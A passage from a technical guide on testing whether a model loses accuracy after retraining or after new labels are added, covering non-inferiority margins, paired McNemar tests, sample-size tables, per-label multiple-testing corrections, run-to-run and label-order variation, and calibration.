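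Some apparent forgetting is a failure to answer in the required form. Models trained on code sometimes put their answer inside a program or gave a number when the test required an option's letter. Harmon and colleagues found that code models appeared to forget a lot when the prompt had no worked examples, but much less when it included them. A team can check for this by counting unreadable answers separately and asking the questions in more than one way.

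### Why "no significant difference" is not enough

An ordinary significance test assumes that accuracy hasn't changed unless there is strong evidence that it has. Small tests rarely provide such evidence, so a team that collects less data is more likely to find "no significant difference". A non-inferiority test instead assumes that performance has dropped by more than the margin, as *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, and the team needs enough data to reject that assumption.

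Because both models answer the same items, only the items whose result changes matter. Let $b$ be the share that turns from right to wrong and $c$ the share that turns from wrong to right, out of $N$ items. The change in accuracy is $c - b$. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, derive the variance that gives its standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{N}} .$$

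Suppose that 4% of 2,000 items turn wrong and 3% turn right. Accuracy has fallen by one point, with a standard error of 0.59 points. The one-sided 95% bound lies 1.645 standard errors below the measured change, at −1.97 points. The same data lead to three different conclusions:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary two-sided test at the 5% level | No significant difference |
| Non-inferiority with a margin of 2 points | Met, narrowly |
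| Non-inferiority with a margin of 1 point | Not met |

The standard test here is the exact McNemar test. Of the 140 items whose result changed, 80 turned wrong and 60 turned right. If the two models were equally accurate, each change would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 11% of the time. That is above the usual 5% threshold, but the data are also compatible with a true loss of almost two points.

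The team has to fix both the margin and the confidence level in advance. Krishnamachari recommends a stricter test, in which the whole two-sided 95% interval must lie above the margin. In the example, that interval runs from −2.16 to +0.16 points, so the test would fail even with the 2-point margin.

The margin should reflect how much harm a loss of accuracy would do. If an archive receives 10,000 photographs of old labels a day, a one-point loss means 100 more errors a day. A team may want one margin for accuracy with all labels allowed, since that is what users get, and a stricter one for restricted scoring, where competition from new labels can't explain a loss. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a study of heart-disease screening, chose a margin below any meaningful difference and about as large as the variation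 between training runs. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixed a margin of 2 points in advance and kept it for all later accuracy comparisons.

Choosing the margin after seeing the results undermines the test, because anyone who knows the bound is −1.97 can pick a margin of 2. *What to make of non-inferiority and equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) discusses this problem and notes that a margin that is too large makes the claim meaningless, while one that is too small can rarely be met. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) avoids the choice by reporting the smallest margin its data support. In the example, that would be 1.97 points, and readers could judge whether it was small enough.

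### How many test items are enough

Testing both models on the same items makes the comparison much more precise. If accuracy in the example fell from 80% to 79%, using two separate sets of 2,000 items would give a standard error of 1.28 points, compared with 0.59 for the paired test. Separate sets would need almost five times as many items per model to match the paired test's precision.

Let $p$ be the share of items whose result changes, $\Delta$ the margin and $L$ the true loss. For an 80% chance of meeting the margin with a one-sided 95% bound, the test needs about

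$$N = \frac{p\,(1.645 + 0.842)^2}{(\Delta - L)^2}$$

items. The table gives the number for a model that has lost nothing on average.

| Margin | 2% of results change | 7% change | 20% change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 310 | 1,080 | 3,090 |
| 1 point | 1,240 | 4,330 | 12,400 |
| 0.5 points | 4,950 | 17,300 | 49,500 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of items needed. A small true loss also raises that number sharply. If 7% of results change, a 2-point margin requires 1,080 items when there is no true loss and 4,330 when the true loss is one point. With that one-point loss and only 2,000 items, the test would succeed about half the time.

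Some results change even when nobody alters the model. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 test items, then repeated the test with different hardware and software. These variations should not affect the answers in theory, but rounding errors changed 1.3% to 2.8% of the results. One method of compressing the model changed 8.7% of the results but barely changed accuracy. Storing some of the model's intermediate values less precisely changed 9.0% and lowered accuracy by 0.79 points, a loss that chance could not explain with so many items. The number of changed results is therefore a poor measure of harm unless the test also shows how many became correct and how many became incorrect.

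Test questions whose results never change add computation but no information. Kübler and colleagues ran the original model ten times on 12,032 questions, with some randomness in its answers, and found 5,604 whose result never varied. After they dropped these, the remaining questions still included 89% of the changes caused by the less precise storage. A team that drops questions this way has to adjust its margin, because the same number of lost answers is a larger percentage of a smaller test.

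### Testing single labels

A test with thousands of items may still have only a few dozen for each label. Suppose there are 100 old labels with 50 test photographs each, and 7% of results change after the new labels are added. The standard error of the change in one label's accuracy is 3.7 points, so the worst of the 100 labels would appear to lose about nine points even if no label's true accuracy had changed.

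Real losses are equally hard to confirm. If six of a label's 50 photographs turn from right to wrong and one turns from wrong to right, its accuracy has fallen by ten points. But if changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this bad or worse would still occur 6% of the time. A team that tests 100 unharmed labels at the 5% level can also expect up to five false alarms. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the level by the number of tests, which gives 0.05%. A label with no gains would then need at least 11 of its 50 photographs to turn from right to wrong before it was flagged. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits only the expected share of false alarms among the flagged labels. Krishnamachari recommends it for large numbers of tests. The team can also retest the labels with the largest falls on new photographs.

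Pooling all the items can give a different result from testing for the largest loss in any single benchmark. Kübler and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 8B with its weights stored in 8 bits. The pooled test found a loss of 0.11 points, which chance could easily explain ($p = 0.21$). The largest-loss test, adjusted for having picked the largest, gave $p = 0.014$. In their simulations, the pooled test was better at detecting a loss spread over many benchmarks, while the largest-loss test was better when only one benchmark was affected.

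Showing that every label is unharmed takes far more data than looking for harmed ones, because each label has to pass its own non-inferiority test. Even if each has an 80% chance of passing, 100 labels will practically never all pass. If a label has 50 photographs and none shows a new error, its true rate of new errors could still be as high as 5.8%. Lowering that bound to 1% would take about 300 photographs without a new error.

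### Repeated runs and label order

The calculations so far cover only the choice of test items for one pair of models. Another run of the same extension might lose more or less. Suppose that repeated runs lose one point on average, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points between runs. The one-sided 95% upper bound on the average loss is then 2.3 points with three runs and 1.5 with ten. Krishnamachari treats ten runs as a practical minimum and 30 as comfortable. *Target leakage* used five and reported their results only descriptively, because five are too few for a meaningful test. A single repeat, as in the protein-token experiment, gives only a rough idea of the variation between runs.

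If the team can't control the order in which labels arrive, that order is another source of variation. In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested all 90 ways to present six classes in three groups of two. For one method on CIFAR-100, the easiest and hardest orders differed by up to 20 points. Most studies try only three to five random orders. Three random orders have a 73% chance of including none of the hardest tenth, and Lai and colleagues found that they greatly understate the variation.

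One proposed test adds groups of new labels in an easy order, a hard order and a random order, using CLIP's text encoder to measure how similar the class names are. The hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same group, so successive groups have little in common. The easy order spreads similar classes across different groups. Most methods were more accurate when successive groups were more alike, though a particular method may behave differently. A team that already knows which labels it will add next can test that order instead.

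### Changes that accuracy misses

In the example at the start, adding the label "wolf" lowered the probability of "dog" for photograph A from 88% to 67%, although the answer remained "dog". A shop that files photographs automatically only when the probability is above 80% would now have to send this one to an employee. Recording the probability of the right label for every test item, before and after adding the new label, would reveal the change.

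A lower probability for an old label isn't necessarily a fault, because the photograph might be of a wolf, and "wolf" is now one of the labels. The relevant property is calibration. When a well-calibrated model gives its answers a probability of 80%, about 80% of them are right. A test of calibration needs old and new items in realistic proportions. On old items alone, even a perfectly calibrated model's probabilities would seem too low, because it gives some probability to new labels, which are never correct for those items.

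For language models, a team should also compare the length of the answers and the shares that are unreadable or refusals. For example, the protein-token training shortened the models' written reasoning far more than it lowered their accuracy.

A search index needs a separate test that searches the old stored vectors with queries from the new encoder. Unchanged answers don't show that those vectors still work with the new encoder.
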